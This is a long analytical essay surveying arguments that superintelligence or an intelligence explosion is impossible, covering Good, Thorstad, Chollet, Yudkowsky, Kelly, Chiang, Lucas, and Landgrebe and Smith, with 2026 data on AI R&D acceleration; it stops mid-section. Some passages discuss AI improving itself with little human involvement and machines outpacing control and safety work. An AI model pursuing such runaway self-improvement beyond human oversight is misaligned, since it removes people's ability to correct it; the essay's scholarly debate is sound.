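# Skepticism about Superintelligence: The Arguments for Impossibility, the Replies, and How Reasoned Doubt Differs from Dismissal

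## What skeptics and believers disagree about

A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. Some well-informed people think one could arrive within a few years, others think no such machine can ever exist, and many hold positions in between that neither side describes well. Human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly every intellectual task a capable human can, is an earlier milestone. The distinction matters because several well-known arguments against superintelligence are arguments against human-level AI. If sound, they rule out both, but refuting them would still leave open whether machines can go beyond the human level.

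Much of the disagreement concerns recursive self-improvement as a route to superintelligence. In this process, AI does the work of building better AI, which then does that work better, with or without humans taking part. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense, the process has already begun. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how far it has gone at one leading AI company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's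 own contribution probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the figure largely on trust.

In the much stronger case of an intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement speeds up and carries AI far beyond human ability in a short time. A research program that doubles its speed once and stays at that speed is not undergoing an intelligence explosion, but one in which each doubling leads to another might be.

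AI in late 2026 is very strong at some intellectual work and poor at other kinds. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers (Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof took months of expert guidance, according to Torres (*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The software tasks that the best models finish half the time have doubled in length every three to four months since 2024, according to figures cited by the philosopher Williams (*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*,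 2026). The models are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR's staff had models design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

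### Good's argument, step by step

The idea of an explosion is older than any of these systems. Irving John Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, used "ultraintelligent machine" for what people now call superintelligence, and argued that the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make." The argument takes up a few lines, and Good left some of its steps unstated. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

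1. People can build a machine with about the intellectual ability of a human.
2. If they can build that machine, they can also build one that far surpasses every human, at a cost that is not prohibitive.
3. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
4. So the machine in premise 2 can design better machines than humans can, including one better than itself.
5. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so on round the loop.
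6. The gains from each round stay large enough, and come quickly enough, for machine ability to run away from the human level.

From these it follows that there will be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good took premise 1 more or less for granted. Premise 2 came from his reply to an economic objection by B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be uneconomical, but replied that for double the cost it could "fairly probably" be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the doubling. Premise 5 is implicit in the text, as Ord points out. Premise 6 is implied only by the word "unquestionably" in Good's prediction of an explosion.

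The inference to premise 4 is stronger than it first looks, at least for one round. Humans designed the first machine, and by definition it designs better than they do. Given the same tools and budget, it should be able to improve on their best work, if there is anything left to improve. In the second round, the comparison with humans no longer helps. The inference now depends on how much better the second machine is at design than the first, and Good offered no argument about that. The philosopher David Chalmers later tried to fill this gap with the thesis that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

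Skeptics reject the argument at different points. Some object to the vocabulary, before they even reach premise 1. They doubt that "general intelligence" names any one thing that a machine could have more of. If it doesn't, "far surpasses" has no clear meaning and the whole list of premises is in doubt. Others accept the vocabulary but deny premise 1. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) places Hubert Dreyfus, John Lucas, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith in this group, as people who deny that machines will reach the human level any time soon.

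A skeptic can also grant premise 1 but dispute premise 2, arguing that human ability lies close to some ceiling, or that machines that learn from human work will stall at about the human level. Hardly anyone disputes premise 3 as it stands. But building AI takes chips, electricity and experiments that run for weeks as well as thought, so a skeptic can argue that premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, because a better designer without better factories may not build a better machine. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come near human intelligence, and directs nearly all his criticism at premise 6.

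Some of these objections would prove much more than others. Refuting premise 1 would rule out superintelligence by this route altogether. If an objection defeats only premise 6, it rules out the explosion, but slow, ordinary engineering might still produce a machine far more capable than any human.

### The singularity hypothesis in three parts

Good's word "explosion" doesn't specify how fast or how far intelligence would grow. Thorstad states the claim more strictly as the "singularity hypothesis," using a three-part scheme from an earlier collection of essays on the subject.

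The first part is a quantity, here the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves. Nobody has a good scale for intelligence, so several recent mathematical models track the computing efficiency of AI instead. This choice matters because, as Ord observes, such models are strictly speaking describing an explosion of efficiency, or of labor, rather than of intelligence.

The second part is that this quantity grows at an accelerating rate and keeps doing so. Ordinary exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, may be too slow to qualify. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Advocates have therefore usually meant something faster. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by Thorstad's account, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months,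 passes a thousand times its starting level before the eighteenth month, and approaches infinity at eighteen months. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is called singular growth. It is a feature of the equations, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen in reality.

The third part is a break in history, in which growth continues until machines are so far ahead of people that the human future depends mainly on how the two deal with each other. Thorstad quotes advocates who set the threshold at a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and Chalmers, who describes a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

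A skeptic can deny any one of the three. For instance, a skeptic can consistently accept that some measure of machine intelligence will rise sharply but doubt that this will bring a break in history, because power over the world may not rise in step with the measure. Refuting the hypothesis would also show only a limited amount, because the hypothesis is strict. If the growth of intelligence cannot keep accelerating through a thousandfold increase, the singularity hypothesis as Thorstad states it is false. But that result would not rule out a machine that does ten times the work of the best research team, which would be enough to upset most people's plans.

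### Five claims

In ordinary argument, "believing in superintelligence" can mean accepting any or all of these:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. An intelligence explosion is possible.
3. An intelligence explosion is probable.
4. Superintelligence, or the explosion that produces it, is near.
5. It is dangerous.

Some of these claims depend on others. An intelligence explosion carries AI far beyond human ability, so anyone who accepts the second claim must also accept the first. Anyone who accepts the third must also accept the second. But someone can accept an earlier claim and reject a later one.

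An engineer might agree with Williams that human abilities do not rest on mysterious mechanisms that no machine could reproduce. She sees no reason why the human brain should be the upper limit of thought, so she accepts that superintelligence is possible. But she has also noticed that every new generation of AI needs more chips and electricity, and that a power station takes years to build however clever its designer is. She therefore expects machines to overtake the best humans one field at a time, over perhaps sixty years, with no runaway phase. She can consistently accept the first claim and reject the third.

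Williams calls a position of this general kind "responsible AI scepticism" and broadly shares it. But he concedes that the reasons behind it show at most that believers are wrong about speed and scale, and that the strongest of them don't challenge believers' view of where AI is heading. The engineer still expects superintelligence, but later and with more warning.

The fourth claim is about dates. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. The miss suggests he underestimated how hard the problem was, and it is a fair reason for caution about later forecasts, but it has no bearing on whether such a machine can exist. The argument about dates continues with better data. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings at Anthropic as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, AI may be less than a year from fully running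 its own improvement. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with figures from inside the AI companies. It finds that projections from benchmarks overstate the length of research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. If Naam is right, the fourth claim is much weaker, but the first two are unaffected.

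Whether an intelligence explosion would be dangerous is a separate question from whether it is likely. Good attached a condition to his remark about the last invention, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." He still hoped for a great deal from such a machine, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early. So a person can think an explosion probable and welcome it. Someone can just as coherently think an explosion unlikely and still worry, since even a 5 percent chance may be alarming. Ord also gives reasons to worry about recursive self-improvement that do not require an explosion. One is that it would probably speed up the building of powerful systems more than the work of making them safe.

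### Three ways to be impossible

The word "impossible" also needs care, because it can mean logically, physically or practically impossible. A married bachelor is logically impossible because the description contradicts itself, so we can know there are none without looking. A perpetual motion machine, such as a wheel that turns a mill forever without fuel, involves no contradiction, but it is physically impossible because the laws of nature rule it out. A bridge that nobody will pay for is impossible only in practice. Engineers know how to build it and the steel exists, but it won't be built unless somebody finds the money.

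Each kind of impossibility requires different evidence. To show that superintelligence is logically impossible, a skeptic has to find a contradiction in the idea or a theorem that excludes it. Lucas, for example, appealed to a theorem of mathematical logic. To show that it is physically impossible, a skeptic has to identify a law of nature and show that a superintelligent machine would break it. To show that it is impossible in practice, a skeptic needs only facts about cost and political will, but such facts go out of date.

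In his 1965 paper, Good estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes," a joke unit worth about 100 million pounds, or a thousandth of what one economist had estimated John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world. This was a sound practical objection to building the machine at the time, but it wasn't evidence that the machine couldn't work. Governments could also create practical barriers on purpose. Ord mentions enforced pauses and bans on certain approaches to recursive self-improvement, and a ban that held would prevent an intelligence explosion even if one were physically possible.

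Improbability is different from all three. Thorstad says his reasons for doubt do not imply that the singularity hypothesis is physically impossible, but he advises giving it low credence until its advocates produce much stronger evidence. Anyone who has looked for a proof of impossibility and failed to find one can still take that position.

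## The argument that intelligence is not the kind of thing that can explode

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion," François Chollet, the software engineer who created the widely used neural network toolkit Keras, expected civilization as a whole to produce superhuman AI eventually. But he denied that such a machine would then design a better one by itself, beginning a series of ever faster improvements. In terms of Good's argument, he rejected the step from a machine that outthinks every human to a machine that builds its own successor.

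His case has four premises:

1. Intelligence is specific to a situation. A mind is good at particular problems, in a particular body and particular surroundings, and no mind is good at problems in general.
2. Surroundings, including culture and tools, limit what a mind achieves far more than its brain does.
3. No human brain has ever designed a mind greater than itself. Civilizations do that kind of work, and a single AI will be no more able to do it alone than a single person is.
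4. Processes that improve themselves are common, and they don't explode. Science is perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and it advances by roughly the same amount each decade.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading advocate of the idea of an intelligence explosion, answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tried only to judge whether Chollet's arguments were valid, not to prove that an explosion will happen. The computer scientist Boaz Barak was more sympathetic. He expected to dislike Chollet's essay but agreed with parts of it, though "in particular not with the title."

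### General intelligence and the "no free lunch" theorem

Chollet's support for the first premise is partly mathematical. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which he takes to mean that no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems. A guessing game with three coin flips shows why something like this is true. A player sees the first two flips and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences:

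HHH, HHT, HTH, HTT, THH, THT, TTH, TTT

Suppose Ann always predicts that the third flip will match the second. She is right for HHH, HTT, THH and TTT. Bob always predicts that the third flip will differ from the second, so he is right for the four sequences that Ann gets wrong. Carol always predicts heads, and she also gets four right. If all eight sequences are equally likely, nobody can expect to do better than four out of eight, because heads and tails are equally likely after any first two flips.

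The result depends on the assumption that all eight sequences are equally likely. Suppose instead that the coin comes from a box of trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails. Then only HHH and TTT can occur, so Ann is always right and Bob is always wrong. Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that the real world is much more like the box of trick coins, because it is full of regularities. After a million heads in a row, for example, the next flip is more likely to be heads than tails.

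In a world like that, some methods are more general than others. MIRI's reply illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a coin's bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next flip is heads, which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. A player who always says "73 percent heads" does well with only one kind of coin, but Laplace's rule gradually converges on the bias of any coin. A human is more general still. Shown HTTHTTHTT, a person sees the repeating pattern and can predict each flip, while Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads.

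This generality has a small drawback. Over ten flips, someone who always says fifty-fifty gives every sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024. Laplace's rule gives ten straight heads a probability of 1 in 11, over ninety times as high, but it gives any particular sequence of five heads and five tails only 1 in 2,772, a little over a third of the fifty-fifty figure. In any world with much regularity, the gain outweighs the loss.

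This answers the theorem decisively. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of Chollet's essay, argued that a superintelligence would have to outperform humans only in this universe. It wouldn't matter that it would be as helpless as humans in a universe of pure randomness.

Chollet also argued from biology that an octopus has an intelligence specialized in being an octopus, and a human has one specialized in being human. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky accepts that brains may come with built-in assumptions about the bodies they control, but replies that humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, though evolution did nothing to prepare them for it. He suggests testing any argument that nothing could be much smarter than a human by asking whether it would also prove that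 humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also have specialized brains and depend on their surroundings, so Chollet's argument seems to fail the test.

Chollet can still say that even a very general mind needs some experience of a new situation before it does well there. Yudkowsky grants this, but points out that nobody has shown that it needs a lot. A machine might take three days or thirty years to learn to use an octopus's body, and we can't work out which from the theorem or the octopus example.

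### Surroundings and the single brain

If the brain were the deciding factor, Chollet argued, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and would "take over the world," but they don't. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language of perhaps 5,000 words, with no writing, and would have had little chance to achieve much. Barak agrees, at least in part. Some individuals have profoundly influenced history, but rarely through intelligence alone.

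Yudkowsky replies that humans differ too little from one another for the comparison to show much. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, and it probably didn't contain elaborate machinery that other brains lack. Suppose an ability needs ten genes working together and half the population has each one. Only about one person in a thousand has all ten, so the ability gives natural selection little opportunity to favor any of them. Complex abilities therefore tend to be ones that nearly everybody has. Einstein and his neighbors probably had brains of the same basic design, and comparing them doesn't show what a different design could do.

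Yudkowsky's example of a different engine is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and became far stronger than any human player. This refutes the general rule that the best human performance is the limit of possible performance. It is weaker evidence about science, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself inside a computer, with the rules supplied and a clear winner every time, while a researcher who studies how cells age has to wait for them to age. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) calls the neglect of this difference "thinkism." He says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

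Chollet's boldest claim, that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process," is hard to believe. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new physical experiments, and guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. Even somebody who thinks 50 is far too high will probably agree that the figure is well above 1, which would make brains a significant bottleneck. But on Yudkowsky's guess, a thousandfold gain in thinking speed yields only a fiftyfold gain in progress, so Chollet had good reason to say that a great deal besides brains matters.

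The third premise has a similar problem. Chollet wrote that a single human in a single lifetime clearly cannot design intelligence, since otherwise somebody would have done it by now, "over billions of trials." A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that, by this reasoning, no unsolved problem could ever be solved. The objection seems right. Nobody proved the Riemann hypothesis between 1859 and 2025, but that did not show that nobody could.

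Yudkowsky also thinks that one brain in one lifetime is the wrong test. An AI could be bigger and faster than a brain, and could specialize in programming in a way humans never evolved to. Groups of people are also less efficient than their numbers suggest. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

Still, Chollet has found a gap in Good's argument. Good's machine surpasses any individual human, but large teams design modern AI systems, using tools and knowledge from many more people. A machine slightly better than the best engineer would add one excellent engineer to that effort, and it would have to outdo the entire field to run the self-improvement loop alone. The natural reply is to run many copies of the machine. Barak accepts that simulating a large population of even average humans at high speed would accelerate science.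 Whether copying closes the gap depends on how many copies the available chips can run and how well the copies work together.

### Whether science advances in a straight line

Chollet's fourth premise is the most interesting because his critics disagree about it. He wrote that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, and that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he cited work by the scientist Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past century or so. If scientific progress were exponential, the total significance of each decade's discoveries would rise steeply. Chollet said that total has stayed flat in physics, biology and medicine, even though the number of scientists and their computing power have grown exponentially.

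He attributes this to friction. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and a larger community spends more of its time communicating.

Barak, unlike Chollet, thinks that science has been accelerating, because scientists use their discoveries to make better tools for further discovery. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that scientific progress has been linear in recent decades but blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified machine. He rejects Chollet's broader claim that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor in each period. The world economy has done roughly that for long stretches, which is enough to refute the claim.

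The flat curve for science is harder to interpret. Experts may judge each discovery against others of its own time, which would hide growth. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggests that people tend to perceive exponential improvement as linear. Chollet himself says in the AI Podcast interview that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear, "because we as a community expect linear progress." If investment fell, easier discoveries would go unclaimed until someone made them. If he is right, the straight line partly reflects how much effort people choose to put in, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if machines supplied the effort.

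When the interviewer asked whether AI could escape this friction, Chollet said no, but called this his intuition and added, "It's not like a mathematical proof of anything." His argument falls well short of showing that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but it remains respectable as a forecast. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that AI will become central to AI research, but that friction will keep the trend closer to linear than exponential.

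### How Chollet's own expectations have moved

In 2017 Chollet wrote of superhuman AIs "developed collectively over centuries." By 2024 he was complaining that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (revisited in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for human-level AI. Chollet thought the industry had put too much into large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. He had probably stopped expecting a wait of centuries, since a delay of five to ten years would matter little on that timescale.

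Chollet had by then created ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to climb from 0 to 5 percent on the original version. In December 2024 the company's o3 system scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," Chollet wrote in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced.

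ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests AI models on simple video games without telling them the rules. *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, a Fast Company Middle East interview from the time, quotes Chollet as saying that "a human is generally intelligent", whereas models were lost in these games because they depended on memorization. In 2017 he had written that there was no such thing as general intelligence. He can hold both views if "general" first meant able to solve every possible problem and now means able to work out unfamiliar ones. But Yudkowsky was defending generality in roughly the second sense, and the case for superintelligence requires no stronger sense.

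Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the new games. It scored 99.9 percent with software that let it carry its reasoning over from one step to the next. These figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

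He had warned in the March interview that even a near-perfect score would not mean human-level AI, since each game takes minutes to learn and people keep learning for decades. He has changed his mind about when AI will reach the human level, but that doesn't commit him to expecting an explosion afterwards. He can consistently expect AGI soon and still expect friction to slow later progress.

### Kelly's many dimensions

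Kelly raises a more basic objection. He thinks that intelligence has many dimensions and that no single scale combines them, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept." It is hard, for example, to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is hopeless at most of what humans do well.

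He is right that many comparisons have no single answer. Suppose we score a squirrel 9 for spatial memory and 1 for reasoning, and a human 4 and 8. The human comes out ahead if we count both abilities equally. If we count memory four times as heavily as reasoning, the squirrel wins by 37 to 24, and the scores themselves don't determine which weighting to use.

But a machine that scores 10 on both beats the human and the squirrel under every weighting, as long as neither weight is negative. The same holds with two hundred dimensions instead of two. If a machine beats every human on every dimension anyone cares to list, "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning for that machine, even without a master scale. The usual definition of superintelligence is already very close to this, since it covers virtually every intellectual task. Kelly seems to rely on the same idea when he predicts that "no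 one entity will do all we do better," because his prediction would be meaningless if the comparison were.

Kelly supports his prediction with the engineering rule that improving a design in one respect makes it worse in another, and that a tool that does everything will lose to specialized tools. He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average human at every physical task. The rule is sound for designs with the same resources. But a superintelligence would only have to beat humans, not specialized machines, and it could have vastly more hardware and electricity than a brain. A general-purpose machine could lose to a specialized machine at every task and still be better than any person at all of them.

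Today's systems provide evidence for both sides. Kelly expected that no AI would be general purpose, but GPT-6 Astra does research mathematics, operates ordinary computer programs and learns unfamiliar games. Its abilities are uneven, however. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists Astra's scores as 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The paper also warns against crediting one system with what several can do. OpenAI says a stronger, unreleased model produced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, while Astra formalized and checked the proof. Adding up the best results of different systems and calling the total a superintelligence is the mistake Kelly describes.

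Kelly's point is a stronger objection to the claim that intelligence could "explode" than to the claim that machines could become "smarter" than us. A machine that beats us on every dimension is smarter, but that doesn't tell us by how much. To say that intelligence has doubled, or that its growth is accelerating, we need a quantity to measure. Kelly complained in 2017 that he could find no output of AI that doubled on a regular schedule. There is one now, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, which has been doubling every few months. But that is one dimension out of many, and its rapid growth does not establish that intelligence as a whole is growing at the same rate. Kelly allowed that somebody might discover a universal measure, and put the chance of an AI singularity at "greater than zero."

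### Chiang's student with an IQ of 350

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter." Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* says the essay examines the fear that programs will design better versions of themselves without end. Chiang sees no reason to assume that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350. A person can be brilliant without knowing what makes a brain brilliant, and a brain's wiring is extraordinarily complicated. He also doubts that speed would help much, because running a human-level program a hundred times faster for a year would be like locking an ordinary programmer in a room for a century with one task.

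In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, the blogger cowtrix replies that the step Chiang describes is too big. Perhaps a teacher with an IQ of 300 can't produce a student with an IQ of 350, but producing one with 301 sounds easier. If that student can produce one with 302, and so on, the fiftieth student will have an IQ of 350.

The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that every student can repeat the step. IQ is an awkward unit for checking this, because it ranks people against a human population and a score of 300 has no real meaning. But if we treat the points as a plain measure of ability and every step adds one point, the fiftieth student reaches 350. If the first gain is one point and each later gain is 10 percent larger than the one before, 19 steps are enough. If each later gain is 10 percent smaller, no student ever reaches 310, however long the chain. Making the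 steps small doesn't tell us which of these cases we are in, but it does show that Chiang can't reach his conclusion just by pointing out how hard one large step would be.

Cowtrix has a better answer to Chiang's demand for understanding. Engineers have repeatedly made AI more capable by giving it more computing power, without understanding the networks that training produced. They routinely add processors to AI systems, although nobody can add a second brain to a person. A machine could therefore help to build a smarter successor while knowing very little about why either of them is intelligent, though somebody or something would still have to make the processors.

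## Arguments from logic and mathematics

Chollet said his doubts did not amount to a mathematical proof, but other skeptics believe they have one. No theorem of logic or computer science is about superintelligence, so each of their arguments needs a further premise to connect its theorem with the conclusion. These premises are much weaker than the theorems, which are mostly sound.

### Gödel's theorem

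A formal system is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with a moderate amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unproved. For a system S, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G." If S did prove G, then S could also prove that this proof exists, which is the opposite of G. A consistent S therefore doesn't prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

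Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows a mind cannot be a machine. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so it corresponds to some formal system and can't produce that system's Gödel sentence. Lucas argued that a human can see that the sentence is true, so the human is not that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has its own Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and went on to claim that consciousness arises from quantum processes.

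The weak step is the claim that the human can see that G is true. Gödel proved only that G is true if S is consistent. To conclude that G is true, the human has to know that S is consistent, and if S describes her own mind, she has to know that her own mind is consistent. But Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if she is a machine, she faces the same limit. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before the paper came out. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies," since people drop a contradiction when they notice it. That seems true of people, but a programmer could write a machine that drops contradictions too.

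Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, added that nobody can write down their own Gödel sentence without a full specification of their reasoning, which may be too complicated for any human to grasp. C. H. Whiteley pointed out that humans have blind spots of the same sort. Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Koellner notes that Gödel himself did not argue that his theorems rule out a mechanical mind. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the standard axioms of arithmetic can verify their own consistency, in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert had in mind. If so, the machine's blind spot is smaller than Lucas supposed.

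Even if Lucas were right, superintelligence would still be possible. A machine can be far better than people at almost every intellectual task and still fail to prove one odd sentence about itself. Lucas himself wrote in 1990 that his argument does not show the mind to be "uniformly better" than the machine, only "one respect better."

In September 2026, a reader's comment under Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* stretched the argument further, concluding that superintelligent machines are "not possible, by any definition." The comment starts from machines that never make mistakes and that exceed humans at everything, including deciding the truth of every logical statement. No human comes near that standard. The commenter accepts that machines that merely make fewer mistakes than people could outperform them at most economically valuable work,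 but would call such machines artificial general intelligence rather than superintelligence, so the disagreement there is mostly about words. Newport wrote only that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a more careful result in the same tradition. Let A be an AI system that examines a computer program and answers "stops", "runs forever" or "don't know". Let P be a program that runs A on its own code, then runs forever if A answers "stops" and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

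If A never makes a false report, it can't report that P stops, because P would then run forever. So A gives some other answer, and P stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can work out from this that P stops, but A can never report it. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time.

Under their strict definitions, an accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. A human-level system must have some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve, so a single problem it has no chance of solving disqualifies it. The theorem does not cover a system that errs once in a billion answers, or one that nobody fully trusts. A second machine that trusted A could also follow the same few steps and correctly report that P stops, so the advantage is not specific to humans. Panigrahy and Sharan state that,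 unlike Lucas and Penrose, they do not aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system.

### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport reconstructs their argument. He writes that they think the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, that the brain is a complex system, and that no mathematics can model a complex system well enough to predict it.

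In his review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists seven features that make a system complex in the required sense. For example, its parts and boundaries change over time, and a steady supply of energy keeps it from settling down. It is also chaotic, so small differences at the start can grow into large ones. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can predict such a system exactly for long.

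But it isn't clear why an AI would need such predictions. Suppose a lab builds a computer model of Maria's brain with a tiny error. After ten minutes the model is thinking about lunch while Maria is thinking about her taxes. The model has failed to predict Maria, but it may be just as intelligent as she is. Simon makes the point with hurricanes. Perhaps nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. An engineer might have to predict a particular person's brain exactly to upload that person, but a human-level AI only has to think as well as people do.

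Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an AI would have to cope with complex systems around it, such as the weather and the stock market, and couldn't model them well enough. Simon replies that people can't either. We board up our windows based on rough computer forecasts. If rough models are enough for people to cope, they should be enough for a machine.

The claim that no mathematics can model the brain could mean that nobody currently knows how to do it, or that no method could exist. Rapaport finds that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, stronger claim but support only the first, largely with examples of methods that fail. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but they think modeling the brain would take a revolution, which Smith described in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) as one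 of "greater significance than the invention of the calculus." That may be a fair estimate of the difficulty, but it does not prove that such a model is impossible. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either.

Engineers also build things that they can't model. Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that no one can fully analyze include steam engines and computers, and people built both. Saba, another reviewer, mentions programs that change their own behavior as they run, which work well even though no mathematical model captures what they will do. According to Rapaport, the book also calls it impossible "to even begin to collect" the data for a neural network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. He noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way.

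Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on the claim that a mind has to be a complex system, even if it isn't a copy of a human one. Simon doubts that this would exclude computers. Neural networks already show several of the seven features during training.

### Whether human behavior is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that thinking is a form of computation, which Lucas denies. But they claim to prove that training on data about human behavior cannot produce a human-like system with realistic amounts of time and data.

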